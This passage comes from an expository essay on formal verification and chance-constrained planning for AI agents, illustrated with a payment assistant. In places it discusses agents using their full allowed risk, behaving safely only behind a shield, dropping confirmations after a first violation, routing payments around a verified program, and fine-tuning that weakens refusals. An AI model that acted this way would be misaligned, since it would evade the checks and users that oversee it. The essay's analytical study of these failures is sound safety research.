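The best-case probability can also be misleading. If we add a third action, dropping the decision without carrying it out, this probability becomes 1 over any horizon because inaction always satisfies φ.

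### What an agent does and what it ought to do

PCTL can express what happens, or how likely it is to happen, but it has no operator for obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) adds one by placing PCTL formulas inside a deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. In this logic, an agent can "see to it" that a formula holds if some strategy open to it guarantees the formula. The agent *ought* to see to it if every optimal strategy guarantees the formula, where an optimal strategy maximises the agent's expected reward over time.

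Their checking procedure follows this definition. It computes the optimal policy, deletes every action the policy does not take, and passes the remaining Markov chain to Storm, an existing model checker. In one test on a laptop processor, it took about 25 seconds to check obligations on a process with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions.

The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a small grid. Wind makes 30% of its moves go in an unintended direction. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route, which almost always crosses a children's playground. The designers want it to satisfy P≥0.75 [¬F playground], meaning it avoids the playground in at least three quarters of flights. A rule that it always avoid the playground would be impossible to meet, since no policy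 can do so with probability above 0.998 in that wind.

The logic defines what an agent ought to do by its optimal policy under the given rewards. The original drone therefore has no obligation to avoid the playground, because its optimal policy doesn't avoid it. A failed check shows designers that the rewards conflict with the requirement, but not which of the two is morally right, and someone still has to supply the requirement from outside.

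Shea-Blymyer and Abbas resolve the conflict by changing the policy, not the rewards. One method adjusts the policy towards avoiding the playground when its compliance is below 0.75, and towards higher reward when it is above. Compliance settles near 0.75, and the expected reward falls from a maximum of 142 to almost 120. A second method adjusts the policy towards both at once, and reaches compliance of nearly 1 with a reward slightly below 110.

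Nobody needed the drone to cross the playground in a quarter of its flights. The last ten percentage points or so bring small gains in speed, and the optimiser takes them because the rule permits crossings in up to 25% of flights. An assistant optimised against P≥0.99 [G≤T φ] could likewise use its full 1% by skipping confirmations where that saves the most time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect the risk that stakeholders will accept, but this doesn't stop an optimiser from taking all of the risk it is allowed.

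Their experiments with a shield, a filter that blocks any action that would break the obligation, also show the difference between "does" and "ought". In 24 randomly generated grids, agents pursuing only reward never broke the rule while training behind a shield, but with the shield removed, their average probability of complying would have been below 0.2. Likewise, an assistant's clean record behind a payment filter would be little evidence of what it would do without one.

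Deontic logic can also express contrary-to-duty obligations, which specify what an agent should do after a failure. In a variant of the example, the drone ought to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7, and if it slips north towards the playground instead, it ought to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6. For the assistant, a similar obligation would be to tell the user about an unconfirmed payment and try to reverse it. The hand-worked chain cannot represent this duty, because nothing that happens after a violation affects the result.

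### Model checking applied to language models

The examples so far use small, hand-written models. A language model can also be treated as a Markov chain whose state is the text so far, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). This chain is far larger, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token continuations.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, make the problem manageable by keeping only the most likely tokens at each step. They add tokens until they reach a set share of the probability, such as 80%, or a set number of tokens, such as 15, whichever comes first. All other tokens go into a single dead-end state. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the text will have a given property, such as containing a gendered word.

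They tested BERT, an early language model, and five others with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on continuations of 2 to 10 tokens. Within five tokens after the words "The player won because", Mistral-7B produced male-leaning text with probability 0.0365 and female-leaning text with probability 0.0030. The chain had about 260,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours.

These figures are exact for the reduced chain but are only lower bounds for the language model. If the kept tokens carry 80% of the probability at each of five steps, the chain covers about 33% of the probability of the model's possible outputs, and less if the 15-token limit is reached before 80%. The model could therefore be much more likely to produce biased text than the chain is. To show that the probability of a violation is at most 0.01, a checker would have to count all omitted text as possible violations,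 so it would need to keep about 99.8% of the probability at each step.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb also checked language models that choose actions. The environment is a Markov decision process, and a program describes each state to the language model in words and reads an action from its answer. The checker follows only the states that those actions can reach, which produces a Markov chain that Storm checks as before.

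The five models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. On a frozen lake of 16 cells, where the intended move succeeds only a third of the time, four of the models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, fell in with probability 0.18. Mistral-7B's probability was 0, but it could reach only four states. The goal is six moves from the start, so Mistral-7B stayed safe by not completing the task, like the assistant that drops every decision.

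In a taxi task, three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel. In a stock-trading task, three had no chance of bankruptcy, one had a probability of 0.15, and the check on the fifth timed out after five hours. Querying the language model takes most of the checking time. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, the check took over four hours on a lake task with only 17 states.

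The method has two further limits for an assistant. It fixes the random seed so that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which removes the randomness that a guarantee about a deployed model would have to cover. The model is also memoryless, meaning that its input includes only the current state and not the steps that led there. A memoryless assistant could not take into account that it had already asked about a payment unless the state recorded it. Engineers can add such facts to the state, but each addition multiplies the number of states, and an assistant's behaviour may depend on any sentence in months of email.

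Larger and more capable models would probably do better on the frozen lake, but they would not make the state space of a mailbox any smaller. In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the rule and able to keep the agent useful, all at once. (A sound method never certifies an unsafe plan, and a complete one never rejects a safe plan.)

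### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is the most ambitious proposal to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI. They argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical systems because testers can miss serious failures. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

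In their definition, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety and be cautious where feasible. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable and should encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

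The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. At level 0 there is no world model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a formally verified abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure.

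On these scales, the hand-worked chain's verifier ranks at the very top because a reader can check the arithmetic. Its specification, φ, is around level 3, a hand-written rule for one limited property. "Human agency is preserved" would need a specification at level 6 or 7, which covers comprehensive safety properties or everything people might want. "Agency" is hard to specify for the same reasons the paper gives for "harm". The predicate is vague, people disagree about edge cases, and a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy.

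The world model is even harder for an assistant, since much of its world consists of people. According to the paper, a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and easy to interpret. The paper suggests giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. In the chain, this would mean replacing the 0.99 for confirmation with the set of things a user might do. A proof could then succeed only if the assistant never acted without a confirmation, however the user behaved.

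### A proof covers the model, not the world

Critics of the programme object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, in which case even a perfect proof would establish little about it. The chain shows how sensitive a result can be to its inputs. If people really confirm with probability 0.98 instead of 0.99, the chance of no violation falls from 0.991 to 0.982 over 11 steps, and from 0.914 to 0.835 over 100 steps. The calculation is correct in either case, so checking it would not reveal which input was right. The inputs have to come from measurement, or from a model that software learns from an agent's past traces.

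*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with ε at 0.001, a proof of complete safety over 100 steps supports a real-world probability of only about 0.905. For the chain's 11-step result to stay above 0.99 after adjusting for model error, ε would have to be below about one in 12,700 per step. Using the formula also requires knowing ε, which cannot be proved from the model.

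Another reply is that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is plausible, but it shows only that such a model could exist inside a neural network, while an audited model at level 3 has to be readable by human experts.

The remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and explicit assumptions can be checked while the system runs. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, monitors check the model's assumptions during the drive and switch to a simpler backup system if any fail. Similarly, an assistant could stop making payments when a bank's website no longer matches the page in its model. But a monitor can check only the assumptions that someone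 thought to write down.

### Where proof has become cheap

In 2025 there was near-consensus on the limits of formal methods. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and concludes that existing methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. It also lists narrower targets, including proofs that AI-written code or the software that contains an AI system meets a precise specification.

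Progress on ordinary software has since been rapid. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would transform the economics of formal verification. Kleppmann reasoned that language models suit the work because a small, trusted program checks every proof, so if a model invents a step, the program rejects the proof and the model tries again. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days.

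The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The project started with tests that feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into statements about all inputs up to a set size. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

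EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a similar proof for a program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

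Even here, the model does not cover everything. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs (jmason.ie, 2026, under the same title). The tests did expose two bugs, including a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language the library was written in. Both bugs were in parts that the proofs did not cover, so the results are good evidence for the proofs as well as for their limits.

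The 2025 caution and the 2026 proofs are compatible because they concern different properties. A processor's instructions have exact definitions, and a program can decide whether another program has crashed, but "informed" and "agency" have no such definition. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modelling the right thing.

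For the assistant, this suggests proving a property of the software around the language model, such as that the payment program contacts the bank only if its log already contains an approval for the same amount and recipient. This property is exact, and a proof could cover every possible output of the language model by treating that output as arbitrary input. Such a proof now looks practical, and it would rule out one route to a violation without requiring an estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

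The proof would not establish that the person read the display or typed the reply. It would also not cover payments that bypass the payment program. For example, the assistant might email the landlord to agree to a direct debit, and the rent would then leave the account every month without an instruction from the program.

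## Planning under a risk limit: chance-constrained control

Model checking takes an agent's behaviour as given and calculates how often it breaks a rule. Control engineers often fix the acceptable risk first, then search for the best behaviour within it. They express this limit as a chance constraint, which sets a maximum probability that a plan will break a given condition. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example.

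A typical problem has this form:

minimise the expected cost, subject to P(φ holds at every step up to T) ≥ 1 − Δ

Δ is the risk limit. With Δ = 0.01, the constraint is the PCTL formula P≥0.99 [G≤T φ], but the planner now has to find a policy that satisfies it. The cost is the quantity the planner minimizes, such as a spacecraft's fuel use or the time a user spends answering an assistant's questions.

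### A limit on each step and a limit on the whole plan

The constraint above is joint because it covers the whole plan, whereas a stage-wise constraint limits the risk at each step separately. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) is an early study of joint constraints. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) that stage-wise limits are popular for systems that run indefinitely, because the probability of never failing over an infinite run is usually zero. They consider a joint limit more meaningful for a task that ends.

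The risk of a violation over a whole run can be much higher than the risk at each step. If the risk is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one violation can be anywhere from 0.01, if all the violations fall in the same runs, to 1, if no run contains more than one.

Joint limits are harder to compute with, so planners usually break them into separate limits using Boole's inequality, also called the union bound. For two steps, the probability that at least one fails is the sum of their separate probabilities minus the probability that both fail, so it cannot exceed the sum. Adding further steps one at a time gives

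P(at least one violation in N steps) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N

where δᵢ is the risk at step i. If the separate risks add up to no more than Δ, the plan meets the joint limit. A joint limit of 0.01 over ten steps therefore allows 0.001 per step if the steps share it equally. The bound doesn't assume that the steps are independent, which is useful because an agent's mistakes rarely are.

The bound can make a plan more cautious than necessary. Ten independent steps with a risk of 0.001 each have a joint risk of 0.00996, close to the bound of 0.01. If the ten steps always fail together, the joint risk is only 0.001, a tenth of what the limit allows. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) argue that most practical problems are closer to the first case, since hitting an obstacle at one moment does not usually mean hitting one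 at another. Schmid and colleagues, by contrast, describe the bound as known to be conservative over long horizons. An assistant that mishandles one bank's website on every task is closer to the second case, and would ask its users more questions than the joint limit requires.

### Sharing the risk unevenly

Ono and colleagues illustrate risk allocation with a racing car that must reach the finish quickly with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at the corner but gains nothing on the straight. A driver who goes close only at the corner therefore finishes sooner than one who keeps the same distance from the wall all the way round, even though both take the same total risk.

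The same reasoning applies to an assistant with ten payments to make and a joint risk limit of 0.01. Suppose a detailed confirmation has a 0.0005 risk of a violation and a short one has a 0.005 risk. The detailed version takes the user one minute for each of nine routine payments, but 20 minutes for the tenth, which has dozens of line items. The short version takes one minute for any payment. Equal shares of 0.001 rule out the short version for every payment, so the user spends 29 minutes. With uneven shares, the assistant can use the short version for the tenth payment, which reduces the user's time to ten minutes and keeps the total risk within the limit, at 0.0095.

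This plan is better by the stated measure, but it saves effort on the payment the user is most likely to misunderstand, because the constraint doesn't distinguish violations by severity. A developer who wants that distinction has to add severity to the problem or set a separate limit for large payments.

Risk allocation is still in use. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), the controller chooses how to divide the risk limit while it is running. A controller that replans like this has to subtract the risk it has already taken from the limit for each new plan. Otherwise, every new plan will start with the full limit again.

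### From a probability to a safety margin

To use its share of the risk, a planner has to turn a probability into something it can act on. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed that under certain conditions a chance constraint has an equivalent with no random elements. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) uncertainty, the equivalent is a safety margin:

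margin = σ × z(δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, and a Gaussian quantity has probability δ of being more than z(δ) standard deviations above its average.

Suppose the assistant moves spare money into savings every evening and must not leave the user's account overdrawn the next day. The day's outgoings average €100, with a standard deviation of €30. For a risk of 0.01, the assistant has to leave €100 plus 2.33 standard deviations, or about €170. If a joint limit of 0.01 is split equally over ten days, each day's risk is 0.001 and the assistant has to leave about €193. If it is split over a thousand days, each day's risk is 0.00001 and the assistant has to leave about €228. Reducing the daily risk by a factor of a thousand therefore less than doubles the margin above average outgoings, from about €70 to about €128.

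That favourable result depends on the Gaussian assumption. Outgoings may have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. A car might occasionally need a new gearbox, for example. The table gives the margin in standard deviations for Gaussian errors, for a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), and for the worst case among all single-peaked distributions.

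| Allowed risk | Gaussian | Student's t | Bound for any single-peaked distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.62 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 5.90 | 21 |
| 0.00001 | 4.26 | 27.7 | 211 |

If the assistant uses the Gaussian margin of 4.26 when outgoings follow the t distribution, the daily risk is about 0.0026 instead of 0.00001. Over a thousand independent days, the probability of at least one overdraft is about 0.92, although the plan was meant to keep it below 0.01.

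The last column comes from the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* (2023) combines with the union bound. The inequality limits the probability of exceeding the mean by λ standard deviations to 4/(9(λ² + 1)), provided λ is above about 1.3. This method requires only the mean and standard deviation, but it is more cautious than necessary because the actual risks are always below the bound. *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances* (2022) instead calculates the margins from the quantiles of the heavy-tailed distribution. This avoids the extra caution but requires knowing the shape of the tail at probabilities such as 0.00001, where there is little data.

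### Any violation, the average number, or the worst cases

Saying that an agent's failures are "limited to 1%" might mean several things. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any violation. Many methods for training agents by trial and error limit the expected number of violations per run. A third measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst runs, such as the worst 1%. The table compares an agent that fails 100 times in 1% of runs with two others.

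| Behaviour | Probability of any violation | Expected violations per run | Average in the worst 1% of runs | Average in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violations in 1% of runs, none in the rest | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| One violation in every run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One violation in 1% of runs, none in the rest | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in 1% of its runs and none in the rest. It satisfies a chance constraint of 0.01, as does an agent that commits a single violation in 1% of its runs. A limit on the expected number of violations can't distinguish it from an agent that commits one violation in every run, because both average one per run. CVaR, the average number of violations in the worst runs, does distinguish them, but its value depends on how many runs count as the worst. For the first agent, it is 100 if the worst 1% of runs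 are counted and 10 if the worst 10% are.

The sum in the union bound equals the expected number of violations, so a planner that keeps this sum below 0.01 would reject the agent with 100 violations. It would also keep the probability of any violation below 0.01, because every run with a violation adds at least one to the total being averaged.

Budgets for expected harm are usually much looser than that. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on average harm can leave a substantial share of cases with harm above any chosen threshold, as long as the share times the threshold is below the limit. For example, a limit of €1 on the average loss per task allows 1% of tasks to lose €100 each.

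Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much this matters for simulated robots. They ran five standard training algorithms on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode, then tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. In the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the problem would have been clear from average costs alone. The exception was the CPO algorithm, whose cost averaged 19 overall but 139 in the worst 10% of episodes.

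No measure is best for every purpose. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of planning with learned models, notes that chance constraints need credible probabilities and that CVaR requires an estimate of the tail. For φ, the probability of any violation matches the wording of "never without confirmation". If the assistant could empty a customer's account in a hundred unconfirmed payments, the customer also needs a limit on the worst runs.

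### Planning from samples

The scenario approach avoids assuming a distribution. The planner draws N independent samples of the uncertain situation, such as N recorded days of outgoings, and finds the cheapest plan that would have met the condition in all of them. The plan might still fail in a new situation. If the planner can adjust d quantities, the probability that the plan's true violation risk exceeds ε is at most

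Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The sum is the probability that N independent trials, each with risk ε, produce fewer than d violations. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) extends the result to problems with several chance constraints.

Showing with 95% confidence that a plan's risk is at most 0.01 takes 299 samples if the plan has one adjustable quantity. An agent fixed in advance needs the same number of clean runs. The plan needs 473 samples with two adjustable quantities, about 1,570 with ten, and about 11,700 with a hundred. The number rises because the planner fits the plan to the samples, and a plan with more adjustable quantities can fit them more closely without doing well in new situations.

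According to *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013), the formula requires that the problem be convex in the quantities the planner adjusts and that every possible set of samples lead to exactly one best plan. Convexity means that if two plans are acceptable in a given situation, any blend of them is acceptable too. Steering around a tree violates this condition, because passing on the left and passing on the right are both acceptable but their average hits the tree. Adjusting a language model's billions of weights is not a convex problem either.

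### When no plan qualifies, or an idle one does

Sometimes no plan meets the risk limit. Schmid and colleagues recommend checking this first by computing the safest possible policy, ignoring every other objective. If even that policy is too risky, the planner should report that the problem is infeasible instead of returning its best attempt. They also suggest checking whether the policy that would be optimal without the limit is already safe enough, in which case the constraint makes no difference.

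Suppose an assistant has ten consequential decisions to carry out, and even its most careful confirmation display leads to a violation 1% of the time. If it carries out all ten, the probability of no violation is at most 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which falls short of a 0.99 limit. If the assistant may drop decisions, it can meet the limit by carrying out one and dropping the other nine, but a planner that minimised only the user's time would drop all ten.

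Ono and colleagues avoid this by putting a chance constraint on the goals as well. In their example, a passenger in a small automated aircraft wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford via a scenic area. The plan must have less than a 1% chance of failing to reach these places as scheduled, and at most a 0.0001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. Staying on the ground satisfies the second constraint but not the first. If no plan can satisfy both, the passenger has to decide which one to relax.

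Tightening safety constraints during training can also make agents less useful, sometimes without making them safe. When Tetteh and Fleming did this on a navigation task with many hazards, the agents' reward fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst episodes stayed above about 130. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within the cost limit and kept the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, but their evidence is observational.

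Even an optimal plan for a joint limit can behave badly. Schmid and colleagues show that such a plan has to keep track of whether a violation has already happened. After the first violation, the run counts as a failure whatever follows, so further caution can't reduce the risk of failure and the plan only minimises cost. An assistant, for example, could stop asking for confirmation after its first unconfirmed payment, which would produce the pattern of 100 violations in 1% of runs.

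Schmid and colleagues also prove that the best plan may be to choose randomly between two policies before the run starts. If the agent always asks for confirmation and never fails under one policy, and never asks and always fails under the other, using the second in 1% of runs exactly meets a risk limit of 0.01. Few customers would accept that as "99% safe". They call such policies potentially controversial, because when every safe action scores poorly on the planning objective, the optimal choice can be an action that is likely to cause a violation.

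### Improving a policy under an obligation

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search for the highest-reward policy that meets an obligation, using the same logic of obligation as the earlier work on the hospital drone. Their algorithm starts from a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the obligation's PCTL formula, then goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it discards any action that would lower the probability of satisfying the formula from that state below the limit. It then switches to the remaining action with the highest long-run reward if that action improves on the current one. The algorithm stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

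Makarova and Abbas present a theorem that their algorithm's policy is a local optimum, meaning that no allowed change to the policy in a single state would increase the reward. A local optimum can be much worse than the best policy overall. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, the rule required the robot to reach a target with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm found a policy with a reward of 26.03, while an exhaustive search found one with a reward of 78.71. Both policies obeyed the rule.

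Occasional random choices among the allowed actions helped the algorithm escape. A stricter rule required the robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. Under this rule, even with its best setting, the algorithm found the top policy in only 42 of 100 runs, though the problem has just six states.

The printed algorithm can also produce policies that break the rule, despite the claim that all of them obey it. The algorithm compares the limit with the probability of success from each state, but the rule applies to the probability from the start. Suppose the limit is 0.85 and the first step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can choose an action that always succeeds or a more rewarding one that succeeds with probability 0.86. The algorithm allows the second action because 0.86 is above 0.85, but the probability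 that the whole run succeeds is then only about 0.77. To enforce the rule, the algorithm would have to recompute the probability of success from the initial state before accepting each change.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Most of these planners need a model of how the world responds to each action. Ono and colleagues assume a linear model with Gaussian disturbances, and Makarova and Abbas need every transition probability. Nobody has such a model for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

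The union bound still applies, because it needs only a limit on each risk. A developer with a joint limit of 0.01 per month could allow 0.004 for payments, 0.004 for messages and 0.002 for bookings, and then test each part separately. This limit is demanding, since a month with 100 consequential decisions leaves an average of 0.0001 for each. The developer has to measure the actual risks, because the assistant's own estimate of its reliability would not be enough.

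Chance constraints can also guide the training of a language model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Entesari and Fazlyab limit this damage using 5,000 examples of safe answers. Their constraint allows at most 5% of these answers to become less likely than before by more than a set amount. Their algorithm makes the ordinary training update if it meets the constraint, and otherwise applies the smallest correction needed.

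In tests of the method, half of the training examples were harmful. One model, Qwen-3.5-4B, gave harmful responses to 36% of test prompts after training on school mathematics problems with the constraint and 64% after training without it, compared with 35% before this training. Its accuracy in mathematics was 27% with the constraint and 63% without. Two competing methods kept harmful responses at a similar level, but the model's accuracy was only about 14%, so these methods limited harm by preventing it from learning the task.

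The method preserved the model's earlier behaviour, but the model responded harmfully to 36% of such prompts, and a 0.99 guarantee would allow at most 1%. The 5% limit applies to the likelihood of fixed example answers, not to what the model writes or does. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this and propose constraining the model's own outputs in future work.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose CVaR level can be set at inference time. This could let a cautious customer choose a stricter level than the default, but the paper gives no rule for choosing the level for a given application.

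A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust only a threshold. *MultiRisk* (2025) uses thresholds on scores to keep a language model within several risk budgets at once. For the assistant, a classifier could score how clearly a user's reply confirms a payment, and the assistant would pay only if the score was above the threshold. The developer would collect 299 episodes, ask reviewers which replies were real confirmations, and set the threshold at the highest score among the replies that were not.

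This is a scenario problem with one adjustable quantity, and it is convex even though the language model is not. At 95% confidence, the probability that a new episode contains an unconfirmed reply scoring above the threshold is at most 0.01. The new episode must come from the same population as the 299, so the bound does not cover an attacker who learns to write high-scoring replies. The bound also depends on the reviewers' judgment, because the assistant will accept "fine, whatever" as informed confirmation if they do.

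## Measuring whether human agency is preserved

φ is only a proxy for agency, so a developer needs a more direct measure to check how well φ tracks agency or to replace it with a better predicate. Some researchers use a model of a person's surroundings to calculate how much control the person has over what happens next. Others score how an assistant treats people in conversation.

### Empowerment

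Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the later states of their surroundings. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

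Suppose a customer tells the assistant each month either to pay a bill or to leave it, and the bill ends up paid or unpaid. The mutual information between the instruction a and the outcome s is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

summed over both instructions and both outcomes. Here p(s|a) is the probability of an outcome after a given instruction, and p(s) is its overall probability.

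If the customer gives each instruction half the time, and the assistant mistakes one instruction in ten for the other, each outcome has an overall probability of 0.5. The outcome matches the instruction with probability 0.9, and a match contributes log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.848. A mismatch has probability 0.1 and contributes log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.322. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or 0.531 bits.

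| How the assistant responds | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Always follows the instruction | 1 bit |
| Mistakes one instruction in ten for the other | 0.531 bits |
| Always pays, whatever the instruction | 0 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 1 bit |

Empowerment is the highest value that any mix of the two instructions can produce. An even mix gives that maximum in this example, so the table also shows the customer's empowerment.

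Unlike φ, empowerment does not reward inaction, since an assistant that never pays anything leaves the customer with no empowerment over the bill. But an assistant that always does the opposite of what the customer asks gets the maximum score, because a customer who noticed the pattern could control the outcome completely by reversing every instruction.

Finding the maximum is hard when a person has many possible actions, so recent work often uses effective empowerment, the mutual information that the person's actual behaviour produces. A customer who says "pay" nine times in ten to an obedient assistant has an effective empowerment of 0.469 bits, although their empowerment is 1 bit. A customer who always says "pay" has an effective empowerment of 0, even though saying "no" would stop the payment. A predicate that required a minimum effective empowerment would therefore classify people with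 settled habits as powerless.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection to attaining goals. Their alternative starts from a list of goals a person might have and does not require knowing which one the person actually holds. They define a person's capability C for a goal as the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, discounted for delay.

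To combine the capabilities into one number, Heitzig and Potham state axioms and prove which formulas satisfy them. Every goal on the list counts equally, and adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing. Raising a capability that is already high, at the expense of a lower one, increases power, so reliable control over a few outcomes beats unreliable control over many. Power also adds up across unconnected areas of life. With some further conditions, these axioms lead to

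power = log₂ Σ C^ζ

summed over the goals, where ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A person who can reach any one of k goals for certain then has log₂ k bits of power. A customer who is sure to reach either of two goals has 1 bit, but one with an even chance of reaching each of four goals has 0 bits, although the probabilities add up to 2 in both cases.

This measure can account for human error. In the earlier example, an assistant finds 40 flights and shows the user only one. If each flight is a possible goal, the user's power is 0 bits. Showing all 40 is not ideal either, because people make mistakes when they choose from long lists. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models of an imperfect chooser, a fairly careful user picks the intended flight with probability 0.34 from a list of 40 and 0.53 from a list of 19. The user's power is 2.21 bits with the longer list and 2.40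 bits with the shorter one, and 19 flights is about the best length for this user. Empowerment would be highest with the full list, at 5.3 bits.

Heitzig and Potham also derive a reason to ask for confirmation, which φ assumes. In their example, a person wants one of two actions, slips 10% of the time when giving or confirming a command, and discounts a goal by 1% for each step of delay. Their formula gives a capability of 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation catches most slips, and the delay from a second outweighs the benefit of catching more.

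The weak point is the list of goals, which all count equally. If the list had forty flights and one entry for "keep my savings", losing the savings would count as a drop of only 0.036 bits. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could weight the goals by how likely the person is to hold them, but the system would then need the knowledge of individual people that their approach was meant to avoid. The calculation also requires a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, and Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large, realistic settings to later work.

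### Influence without getting what one wants

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that the two measures are linked by goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens. Goal revelation describes how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching events. It can never exceed empowerment, and enough power guarantees a minimum amount of it. But a person can have high empowerment or high goal revelation and still be unable to reach any goal.

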